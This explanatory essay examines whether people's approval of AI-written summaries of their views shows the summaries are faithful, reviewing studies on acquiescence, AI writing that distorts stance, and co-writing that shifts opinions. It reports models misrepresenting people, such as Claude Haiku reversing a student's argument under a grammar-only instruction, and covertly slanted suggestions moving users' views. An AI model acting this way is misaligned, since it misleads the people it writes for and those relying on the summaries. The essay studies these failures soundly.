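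*Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports five surveys in which 15,159 participants saw tests of answer quality at randomly assigned points, either early, in the middle or late. The effects of position were mostly modest, went in both directions, and differed by type of question.

So fatigue is a weaker explanation for false approvals than acquiescence, at least in short checks. The median participant in the values-card trial finished in 15 minutes, and probably few were exhausted by then. An assembly that asks people to approve its conclusions after several hours is more like the household interviews. All of these experiments used ordinary survey questions, though. Comparing a summary with one's own words takes more effort than rating an item on a scale, so effects that are small in a survey could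 be larger in a check.

### Rating an AI interviewer after a long call

A survey's length can also affect what people say about an AI system. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues tested an AI interviewer that several of them had built. It phoned 104 members of a paid US survey panel and told those who answered that they were speaking to an AI. In the second round of calls, it randomly used either a 123-question survey or a version with 46 of those questions.

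Several days later, a human interviewer phoned people to ask about the experience. Those who had received the short survey rated the AI better, including on how well it had understood them and how natural it sounded. Everyone had spoken to the same AI, though, and the researchers found no substantial difference in its behaviour when they reviewed the recordings. Some people may therefore have judged the AI's understanding partly by the length of the call. An organiser could get better ratings by cutting questions, even if the system understood people no better.

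The comparison establishes little more than that possibility. Only 24 people answered the follow-up, so a few unusual answers could have produced the difference. The short and long groups gave similar ratings at the end of the AI's own call, but only people who finished the survey reached that question, whereas the follow-up included some who had hung up partway through. Of those who began the long version, 57% finished, compared with 73% for both versions together. The long survey may have scored worse in the follow-up because that sample included more of its annoyed participants. Nobody checked a summary, so the ratings don't show whether people would approve a misleading one more readily after a long call.

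### Politeness to a machine and to its owners

The two sets of ratings could also differ because of who was asking. At the end of the call, the AI itself asked people to rate the call, whereas in the follow-up they could criticise the AI to somebody else. People often soften criticism when its target is listening, and experiments led by Clifford Nass at Stanford in the 1990s found that they did this even with computers. Participants rated a computer more favourably when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another one or on paper. Those computers were far less humanlike than an AI that talks on the phone, so people could be more polite to the AI, though they have also had decades to get used to machines.

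Other evidence suggests that people are franker with a machine. Leybzon and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer was involved. In their own follow-ups, most people said they felt at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human, and six people in the second round felt more comfortable. Nearly half of the Brazilian software developers also felt less pressure with a chatbot. But someone who is comfortable telling a machine about crime or money may still be unwilling to tell it that it has misunderstood, and may find it easy to talk to because she doesn't intend to argue with it.

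People who feel unobserved may answer carelessly as well as frankly. Leybzon and colleagues noticed a couple of people giving the same answer to a series of questions without hearing each one out. They suspect that some people do this more freely with an AI because they feel less accountable to it, but could not test this. If they are right, replacing the human interviewer with an AI would lead fewer people to approve a summary out of politeness, but more to approve it without paying attention.

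The reversed statement does not help the council detect politeness. Someone who wants to be kind will agree that the summary represents her views and disagree that it does not. Her politeness raises approval under both wordings, so it cancels out of the gap between them and stays in the corrected figure. In the example with 400 residents, the 78% who seem to approve after the correction would still include everyone who approved out of politeness.

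Schuman and Presser suggested that some people agree because the questioner has higher status. In Ruth's case the questioner is the council, whatever software it uses. She may not care about the model's feelings, but if her mother is waiting for a council flat, she might not want to look like a nuisance when her name is on the answer.

Many tests of AI-written summaries use paid participants, who may have other reasons not to object. On Prolific, which supplied participants for both the values-card trial and Wu's experiment, researchers review submissions and can refuse to pay for them. A participant may worry that an objection will look like a failure to follow instructions, even if the researchers would never reject a submission for that. Objecting also takes time, which lowers the participant's hourly pay. If a 15-minute task pays £3, she earns £12 an hour, but only £9 if she spends another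 five minutes correcting a summary.

The religious participant in the values-card trial still objected three times, so these pressures do not silence everyone. The pressures might help explain why nine people in Wu's experiment described the swaps only in the questionnaire afterwards, when they had nothing more to lose by mentioning them. These people may also have worked out what had happened only when the questionnaire prompted them.

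### Why a wrong summary can do as well as a right one

All of these pressures favor a yes when the question is "Does this represent you?" with a yes button, because yes is the most agreeable, quickest and politest answer, and the safest for someone waiting to be paid. In the household interviews in Liberia and Malawi, a tired person had a reason to say no, which could at least offset any habit of saying yes. In Ruth's check, only her own interest in the text counters the pressure to say yes. With the current form, the errors add up instead of cancelling out, though the council could change the format to make yes less convenient.

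People who approve a summary out of habit, tiredness or politeness do so whatever it says. Suppose 60 of every 100 residents approve this way, and the other 40 compare the summary with what they wrote. If the summaries are accurate, perhaps 38 of the 40 approve, and the council records 98% approval. If every summary leaves out a condition and half of the careful readers miss it, as the Swedish tablet users missed half of their altered answers, 20 of the 40 approve and the council records 80%. Approval among careful readers has fallen from 95% to 50%, but the 60 automatic approvals hide most of that drop, and a council that saw only the 80% would probably consider it a good result.

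## How a model's wording wins approval

Even residents who compare a summary with what they wrote may approve it because it is well written. If Ruth presses yes because she likes the writing, her answer is evidence of how well the model writes, and the council learns very little from it about her views on the bus.

In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested what people approve when a model writes out their political opinions, and how the result looks to strangers.

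### What people accept as their own opinion

The 1,501 writers in the main study were UK adults, sampled to match the census by age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political proposals, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for them. Röttger and colleagues used versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek from mid-2025, and asked the writers to edit the result "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". Finally, the writers chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

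This should be a much better check than Ruth's, because the writers had just worked out their reasons and put them into words, and they could edit the text rather than only click yes.

The writers accepted 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged and mostly made small changes to the other 23%. The typical edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original draft, where 1 means identical. Some writers may just have wanted to finish, since editing takes time and they were paid participants. But choosing between two finished paragraphs takes almost no effort, and when asked to do that, they preferred the AI paragraph in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%, with no preference in the rest.

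In 52.1% of the cases where people preferred the AI paragraph, they explained their preference by saying that it reflected their opinion better than what they had just written themselves. These cases make up about a third of all the cases in the study.

### How the writers looked to readers

A separate panel of 10,017 adults read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them or that some came from AI. Each reader rated about ten paragraphs on 29 questions about the text and its author. Röttger and colleagues counted it as a distortion if readers systematically got a different impression of people from the AI paragraphs than from the people's own. Their main analysis included the writers' edits and excluded cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, so the distortions concern texts that people might really have sent.

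On a 100-point scale, readers rated the AI paragraphs' writers four to five points more extreme in their opinions and seven to eight points more confident. They rated the paragraphs themselves about nine points clearer and 23 points more informative. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry to readers, who were much more likely to think them well educated and well paid.

A difference of four or five points hardly matters for one person, but a consistent one can change how a whole town looks. Suppose supporters of the Mill Lane closure would average 70 and opponents 30 if officers read the residents' own words. If the model's wording moves each side 4.5 points further from the middle, the gap grows from 40 points to 49, and the town looks more divided to the council than it is. Readers also rated the AI paragraphs as more alike than the human ones on most of the 29 questions,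 including how confident the author was, so officers would find it harder to tell a hesitant resident from a determined one.

These impressions seem to affect what readers do. In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20p in each round and let them pass some of it to a paragraph's writer. The sum would triple, and the writer might return part of it. Readers passed on about 1.6p more for AI paragraphs. In another experiment with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions about 1.4 points further towards the text's position than human paragraphs did. Both effects were strongest where the AI paragraph had most changed readers' impressions of the writer. AI paragraphs that had changed those impressions little were no more persuasive than the writer's own.

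But the measure of change averages 20 qualities, including clarity and informativeness. Many of the pairs with a large change probably contain a weak human paragraph and a fluent one, and better writing alone might explain much of the extra trust and persuasion.

The writers would have minded some of these changes. Röttger and colleagues asked them to rate how acceptable they found various effects of AI assistance, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 81 to making their writing clearer and 35 to making their political stance seem more extreme. Yet they accepted paragraphs that made their stance seem more extreme. Their ratings and choices are consistent if they didn't notice that a paragraph went further than they would have. Many people similarly failed to notice false feedback on their past answers.

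### Approving reasons the model made up

Röttger and colleagues varied how much information about the writer the model received. It was given only the number from 0 to 100, only the bullet points, or the full paragraph with an instruction to "improve" or "rewrite" it. The table gives the average change in readers' ratings, in either direction, across the 20 questions with a 100-point scale.

| What the model received | Average distortion |
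|---|---|
| The rating only | 10.2 |
| The bullet points | 9.8 |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 5.9 |
| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.5 |

Giving the model everything the person had written roughly halved the distortion. The council's model has Ruth's whole comment, so the last two rows are closest to her case. But none of these instructions was to write a summary. Summarizing also means choosing what to leave out, which could increase the distortion.

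The first row is more informative about approval. There, the model received only a rating, such as 80 for compulsory vaccination, and had to make up the reasons. Even so, the writers edited fewer than 30% of these paragraphs and preferred them to their own more than half the time. Because the model had never received their reasons, the writers were agreeing with reasons that somebody with their rating might plausibly give, not confirming that it had reported theirs correctly.

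Psychologists have long known that people accept general descriptions as personal ones. In 1948, Bertram Forer gave a personality test to a class of psychology students and later handed each of them a sketch of their character. On average, they rated how well it described them at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. All the students had received the same sketch, much of it taken from an astrology book. It included statements that the reader is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, and has a good deal of unused ability. Hardly anyone would call these statements false, but the students mistakenly treated the good fit as evidence that the psychologist had learned something about them in particular.

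The political writers could judge their summaries better than Forer's students could judge the sketch, because they had just listed their own reasons and could compare. A well-known policy also has a limited number of common reasons for supporting it, so a model will often guess some of the right ones. Still, a summary made of widely shared reasons can win approval in the same way as the sketch. The remark about "accessible public transport for older people" fits Ruth, but it would also fit the father who wants Mill Lane shut all day. The same effect may explain some of the high ratings given to the reused values cards.

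Vague wording can also make someone's view sound firmer. Ruth's summary leaves out her condition about the bus, so she seems more in favour of the closure than she is, and an officer who reads it will learn less about her reasons.

### A fairer paragraph that fewer people preferred

To test whether writers accept distorted paragraphs because they don't know about the problem, Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment with 669 new writers. Before editing, and again before choosing a paragraph, one group had to click through a notice that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and make people seem less open to changing their views. A second group read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, a third read both messages, and the rest saw no notice. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

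Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably does not explain why people prefer AI writing, which goes a little further than their result supports. The notice told writers what AI tends to do, but a writer who believed it would still have to work out whether the AI had done it in the paragraph she was reading. Each notice also went to fewer than 200 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Warnings do help in some settings. In experiments on medical decisions, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that people followed fewer wrong recommendations when the researchers stressed the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy. Perhaps people can check a medical recommendation against the facts of the case more easily than they can judge how extreme their own opinion sounds to a stranger.

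In a further experiment with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues changed the AI paragraph itself. First they added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The paragraphs still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, and the difference could have been chance. (Both figures are higher than in the main study partly because the models here worked only from bullet points.)

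The other approach, called reranking, had the model write ten paragraphs and then picked the one that should distort the writer's stance least. To do this, the researchers trained two models on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicts where readers would place the author of an AI paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100. The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would place the author of the writer's own paragraph. The system then calculates

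extra extremity = |predicted position of the AI paragraph − 50| − |predicted position of the writer's own paragraph − 50|.

Suppose readers would place a writer at 70 from her own paragraph, which is 20 points from the middle. An AI paragraph at 82 is 32 points from the middle, so its extra extremity is 12. One at 66 is 16 points from the middle and scores −4, because it makes her seem slightly too moderate. The system penalises both kinds of error, but it multiplies the first kind by 0.688 and the second by 0.448, because 68.8% of writers had objected to seeming more extreme and 44.8% to seeming more moderate. The penalties are then about 8.3 and 1.8, and the system chooses the paragraph at 66. (The formula ignores which side of the middle a paragraph is on, so one at 30 would get no penalty at all. That probably matters little, since the model would rarely argue against the bullet points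 it was given.)

Reranking cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own also fell, from 58.9% without any intervention to 48.8%. The reranked paragraphs had also lost some of AI's other benefits, with the gains in how confident and how clear writers seemed each falling by about 27%, and the gain in how knowledgeable they seemed falling by about 17%.

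### Choosing a model by its approval rate

This result is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by approval. If the council tried both versions on residents and kept the one that more of them preferred to their own writing, it would keep the ordinary version, which produces about twice as much distortion.

The same thing can happen with a single omission. Imagine two versions of Ruth's summary, one that keeps her condition about the bus and a smoother one that drops it. Dropping such conditions loses the approval of residents who notice, while the smoother wording gains the approval of residents who like how it reads. The version without the condition gets more approvals whenever

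gain from smoother wording > share of residents who compare closely × share of those who notice the omission.

If one resident in five closely compares the summary with their own views and half of them notice the missing condition, leaving it out lowers approval by 10 percentage points. Smoother wording that raises approval by 11 points more than offsets this. If a developer then trains the next model on these approvals, that model will leave out conditions more often, although nobody wanted it to.

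Approval can work against fidelity in this way only if people overlook many of the errors and the qualities that make a text appealing are correlated with errors. If appealing texts were just as accurate as others, choosing by approval would do no harm. Röttger and colleagues provide evidence of such a correlation, at least for extremity. The more extreme an author seemed to readers, the more confident the author tended to seem (a correlation of 0.60) and the clearer the writing (0.52). When reranking reduced extremity, the qualities most closely correlated with it fell the most.

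The conflict may still be avoidable. For example, "Ruth supports the closure only if the number 9 can still get through" is clear, confident and faithful. Reranking was limited to ten paragraphs by the same model and used stance alone, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model could do if a developer trained it for both clarity and fidelity. That training would require a measure of fidelity that doesn't depend on approval.

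Röttger and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection produced the distortions, because developers train chat models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Their experiments did not test this. The Habermas Machine is a clearer case, since it predicts how much people will agree with each of its drafts and selects among them on that basis.

### Essays that lose their position

AI can also make people sound less decided than they are. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 27 of those had it write a large part of the essay. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without AI.

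This figure is a relative increase in the share of neutral essays. It is easy to misread, especially since the paper's introduction calls it a "70% change in the argumentative stance". If 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, for example, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be neutral.

Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned who could use AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the essays and compared the results between groups, which can't show how many heavy users held a firmer opinion than their essay expressed.

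The finding seems to contradict Röttger and colleagues, whose writers came across as more extreme. The results probably differ because the models were given different information. In the British study, they received a person's rating, reasons or paragraph and wrote in support of that position. Some of the heavy users in the American study probably gave the model little more than the question, and without a stated opinion a model will tend to cover both sides. If so, an organiser could not fix the distortion by toning every text down a little, because some texts would need to be made stronger.

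The heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice, and somewhat less creative, than people without AI rated theirs, but they were just as satisfied with the result. A council that asked residents only whether they were satisfied with their summaries would miss this kind of loss. Voice is separate from fidelity, though, since a summary could sound nothing like Ruth and still keep her condition about the bus.

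Abdulhai and colleagues also studied the use of AI to correct a finished text, which most people would consider safe. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them. One instruction was to correct only the grammar. In one essay, the student had argued that the benefits did not outweigh the "persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the argument. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A student who glanced at the conclusion would have found roughly her own opinion.

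The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some about its content, which may have prompted changes beyond grammar. However, Abdulhai and colleagues report that the comments generally made the models' revisions less uniform. They write that the models often changed a student's conclusion, but they support this with examples and a measure of how far the meaning of the whole text moved, rather than a count of changed conclusions.

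When told to make minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31% to 56%. Students revising their own essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Personal experience tends to disappear with the pronouns, as "my mother" did when the model summarised Ruth's comment.

### When a draft changes the writer's opinion

A draft can also change the opinion it is supposed to express. The person then approves it sincerely, and it may accurately describe what she thinks by then.

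In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 Americans write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed, and could accept them word by word or ignore them. Without telling these participants, the researchers had instructed the model to argue to some of them that social media is good for society and to the rest that it is bad.

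People who wrote with a model's suggestions favouring social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Suggestions against social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Most people did not simply accept what the model offered. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any of its words. Even when the suggestions opposed their own view, more than half of people agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable".

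Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had believed before they started, because stating an opinion beforehand might have made them stick to it. These recollections also leaned slightly towards the model's side. This is a particular problem for participant verification, because if a draft also shifts Ruth's memory of what she used to think, she will compare the draft with that altered memory.

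*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without AI suggestions. Attitudes also shifted among those who accepted none of the suggestions. People who instead read the model's arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect.

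In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance. People who then wrote with the slanted suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while those who wrote alone did not. Telling people about the slant, before or after they wrote, made no difference. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who had AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

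These experiments probably exaggerate the effect on Ruth. The researchers told the models to take a side, whereas the council wants a neutral summary, and any slant in it would be accidental and weaker. She also finished her comment before the model wrote anything. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This seems sensible, because it at least leaves a record of what he thought. But the writers in the British study also wrote down their thoughts first, and they still chose the model's version in most cases. Those choices don't show whether their opinions changed too.

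### Clarifying an opinion or changing it

Much of this evidence treats a person's own writing as the standard, but people don't always write what they mean. In the British study, paid participants had to write at least 100 words. Some probably struggled to explain their reasons, and others may have sounded milder than they felt. If an AI paragraph made such a person seem more confident, readers may have understood her better. A draft can also help someone work out what she thinks. Ruth might read the line about older people and realise that she does care about all of them, and that her mother's stop was only the first example she thought of. If drafts often help in this way, that could explain why many people said the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own.

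We can't tell from the rise in extremity whether this happened. The table shows two invented writers who rate their agreement with a proposal before seeing any AI text.

| | Own rating | Readers' estimate from own paragraph | Readers' estimate from AI paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 80 | 68 | 77 |
| Beth | 60 | 61 | 70 |

The AI paragraph makes both Amir and Beth seem nine points more extreme. This reduces readers' error about Amir from 12 points to 3, but increases their error about Beth from 1 point to 10. Readers of the table can tell the two cases apart only from the first column.

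Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions. They report that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate, which is evidence against the idea that the models were mostly bringing out what people really thought. But the article covers this in one sentence and names only confidence as an example, so it is unclear whether readers became worse at judging a writer's stance, and if so, by how much. The same data would allow the comparison in the table, because all the writers rated their agreement before they saw an AI paragraph and readers estimated their stance from both texts. A person's rating of her own stance is also an imperfect standard, but the AI paragraph cannot have influenced it.

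However, checking whether a draft matched the person's initial view does not distinguish clarification from persuasion, because either can change the view a person expresses. Comparing drafts with different slants can help. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned the slant each person saw, so the two groups should have held the same opinions on average beforehand. If the suggestions had only helped people see what they already thought, the groups would still have agreed on average afterwards. They did not, so at least part of the change was persuasion, though some people in each group may also have clarified their views.

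The council could run a similar test on its summaries. Before showing residents a summary, it could ask them a few concrete questions, such as whether they would still support the closure if the number 9 had to take another route. One group of readers would then predict each resident's answers from the resident's comment, and a second group would predict them from the summary. If the summary is clearer than the comment, the second group should predict more accurately. In Ruth's case the second group would do worse, because her comment makes it fairly plain that she would withdraw her support, and the summary suggests she would not.

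The council could test whether the summaries also change people's minds by randomly showing each resident a version that keeps their conditions or one that drops them, then repeating the questions. Suppose Ruth now says she would accept another route for the bus. She may have thought it over. But if residents who saw the version without their conditions give them up more often than the others, the wording of the summaries has changed what people think.

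## Working out how much a yes proves

If the council shows some residents a summary that leaves out their conditions, it can also count how many of them approve that summary. Most organisers never collect this figure. They report a single approval rate that combines approvals of good and bad summaries.

### How three rates produce one approval figure

Suppose that every summary is either faithful or unfaithful. This is a simplification, since a summary can be partly right, so the council has to draw a line. It might call a summary unfaithful if it changes or leaves out something that affects what the resident wants the council to do, which would include Ruth's summary. Three rates then describe the check:

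- *f* is the share of summaries that are faithful.
- *a* is the share of faithful summaries that people approve.
- *b* is the false acceptance rate, the share of unfaithful summaries that people nevertheless approve.

Of all the summaries, a share *fa* are faithful and win approval, and a share (1 − *f*)*b* are unfaithful and win approval anyway. The approval rate that the council observes, *p*, is the sum of the two:

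*p* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

The chance that an approved summary is faithful is the faithful approvals divided by all approvals, or *fa*/*p*.

In an invented example, the council checks 1,000 summaries, of which 800 are faithful. Residents approve 95% of the faithful ones and reject a few because they dislike the tone or have changed their minds. The table compares a lenient check, in which residents also approve 80% of the unfaithful summaries, with a strict one, in which they approve 20%. (The 80% is what the council would get if 60 residents in 100 approved automatically and half of the other 40 missed the error.)

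| | Lenient check (*b* = 0.80) | Strict check (*b* = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of faithful summaries | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Approvals of unfaithful summaries | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Approval rate, *p* | 92% | 80% |
| Chance that an approved summary is faithful | 760/920 = 83% | 760/800 = 95% |

Each summary had an 80% chance of being faithful before anyone answered. A yes in the lenient check raises that chance only to 83%. Approval is 12 points lower in the strict check, but each yes is much stronger evidence that the summary is faithful, so choosing between the checks by approval rate would lead to the wrong choice.

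A yes multiplies the odds that a summary is faithful by *a*/*b*. The odds start at 4 to 1. A yes on the lenient check multiplies them by 1.19, and a yes on the strict check multiplies them by 4.75, raising them to 19 to 1. If *a* and *b* are equal, a yes is no evidence, however many people say yes.

Automatic approvals also limit how good a check can be. If 60 of every 100 residents approve without reading, *b* can't fall below 0.60. Even if the other 40 judged every summary perfectly, an approved summary would be faithful only 87% of the time.

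### Estimating fidelity from approval

In practice the council knows *p* and wants to know *f*. Rearranging the first formula gives

*f* = (*p* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. Anyone using it first has to measure *a* and *b* on a calibration set, a set of examples whose right answers are already known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the grader does better than guessing, so *a* has to be larger than *b*.

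The estimate becomes unreliable as *b* approaches *a*. The table shows what the council would conclude from the same 92% approval for different values of *b*, with *a* held at 0.95.

| False acceptance rate, *b* | Estimated share of faithful summaries, *f* |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 |

So 92% approval could come from a model that gets one summary in 25 wrong or from one that gets most of them wrong. Small errors in *a* also change the estimate. If residents really approve 97% of faithful summaries, the estimated share of faithful summaries at *b* = 0.80 falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

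*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability when models do the grading, but models can be much better graders than the residents in the lenient check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of items from different reviewers into similar and not similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly marked 3 of the other 94 as similar, so *a* was 0.87 and *b* was 0.03. With a gap that wide between *a* and *b*, a one-point error in *p* shifts the estimate of *f* by about 1.2 points. In the lenient check, where the gap is 0.15, the same error shifts the estimate by nearly 7 points.

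The researchers also had to assume that the two rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs they wanted to classify. A council would similarly have to assume that residents checking a summary at the end of a long consultation are as careful as those in its pilot.

The council can measure *b* only roughly with a small test. If 50 residents each receive an unfaithful summary and 40 approve, the 80% approval rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. The true *b* could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91, which would put *f* anywhere from 0.88 down to 0.25. With 1,000 residents, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, and *f* lies between 0.76 and 0.83.

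These ranges are still too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in *p* and *a*. Chance can move the approval rate for 1,000 summaries by about 1.6 points, which shifts the estimate of *f* by 11 points in the lenient check but only 2 in the strict one. The council would therefore gain more from making the check stricter than from collecting more approvals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval with the corrected figure, and proposes a way to split a calibration set between the two kinds of example to make the interval as short as possible.

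### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure *b* is to take summaries that staff have found faithful, put a known mistake into each, and count how many people approve them. The council would also have to show unaltered summaries to other residents to measure *a*.

When tests of this kind are run on AI systems, the results depend heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that clinicians also have trouble spotting omissions, the kind of error in Ruth's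 summary.

Litvak did not measure false positives, so the results give the equivalent of *b* but not *a*. A system that objected to every sentence would have caught all 100 errors.

Errors that are easy to spot make a check look better than it is. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for planted errors in documents. It found 75% of the absurd insertions but only 50% of the sentences whose meaning had been reversed, though the sample was small. Suppose the council planted obvious mistakes in some summaries, such as a sentence saying that Ruth wants a monorail, and residents approved half of those summaries. With *b* at 0.50, the council would calculate that 93% of its summaries were faithful. If residents approve 80% of summaries with ordinary errors, *b* should be 0.80, and the correct figure for faithful summaries is 80%.

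To avoid this, staff could read a few hundred summaries, list the mistakes the model makes, and plant the same kinds in the same proportions. Litvak acknowledges not knowing how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a planted-error test on people who were responsible for the text they were checking. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors. That suggests a false acceptance rate of 65% to 75%. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Some evidently edited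 a draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove to the council that a resident has checked the whole text.

This was a small test in a single hospital system. The physicians needed medical knowledge to find the errors, whereas Ruth only needs to know her own view. But the physicians had a stronger reason to read carefully, because a patient might act on the reply.

People can do much better. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one in eight remained. Speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which are easier to see than omissions. Careful review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note.

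Studies of this kind often report a single accuracy figure, which can hide a poor check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether each of 15 AI answers about three articles was correct, and were right 80.8% to 85.7% of the time, depending on what supporting information they had. In the invented lenient check, residents would also judge 80% of the 1,000 summaries correctly (760 correct approvals and 40 correct rejections), but so would someone who approved them all without reading them.

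That study also excluded articles for which participants had not looked at enough of the supporting information, and replaced participants who repeatedly looked at too little. This is sensible when comparing tools, because people can't benefit from a tool they don't use. But a council measuring *b* should keep such people in, because anyone who approves a summary without looking at their own comment contributes to the false acceptance rate.

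### Showing people someone else's text

The council could instead show Ruth a summary of a neighbour's comment. If residents approve these summaries nearly as often as their own, a yes mostly means the text is roughly suitable. The neighbour should support the closure, as Ruth does, because a summary opposing it would be as easy to reject as the monorail.

A swapped summary may happen to match the recipient's views, so some approvals will be justified. A resident who rejects a neighbour's summary could still miss a small error in her own.

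*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports the closest equivalent. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for about a month and also completed a survey of their values. A model then answered five questions as if it were each person, on topics such as the responsibilities of the wealthy. It wrote four versions of each answer, and participants rated how much each version was "like me" without knowing how the model had produced it. The researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale.

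| What the model based its answers on | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77 |
| The person's survey answers | 73 |
| Randomly chosen values | 51 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 35 |

These people could clearly tell their own values from others. But answers based on random values still scored about halfway up the scale, and one participant said such a general answer could cover any kind of value. The chat version's lead also depends on the comparison, at 42 points over the opposite values but 26 over the random ones. Part of the lead may come from style, because the model imitated how people wrote in their chats, and Yun and colleagues acknowledge that participants rated style and opinion together. The participants were mostly in their early twenties and came from the researchers' own networks.

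A generic text can be an even harder comparison. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026), 20 employees of one organisation let a model build a profile of how they communicate from 90 days of their messages and meeting transcripts. They then rated how well replies to imagined workplace situations matched them, without knowing how each reply had been produced. Replies based on the profile averaged 3.33 out of 5, replies from a model that knew nothing about the person averaged 3.09, and replies based on the person's own questionnaire answers averaged 2.95. The profile added 0.24 points to the generic score, but a researcher who tested it alone might have credited it with the whole 3.33.

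Comparisons of this kind work only if the ratings have room to differ, and on the abortion slates nearly everything scored close to the top. A swap test also needs ratings both from the people who wrote the opinions and from people who didn't. None of the 4,500 raters in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had written the opinions in the summaries, so the paper supplies only half of the test. If the people who wrote them felt no better represented than these raters did, the ratings would be little evidence of whether the models had reported anyone accurately.

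### Repeating the check

The council could also show Ruth the same summary a few days later. If she now rejects it, either she has changed her mind or at least one of her answers was careless. This test needs no false summaries and would expose people who press buttons at random.

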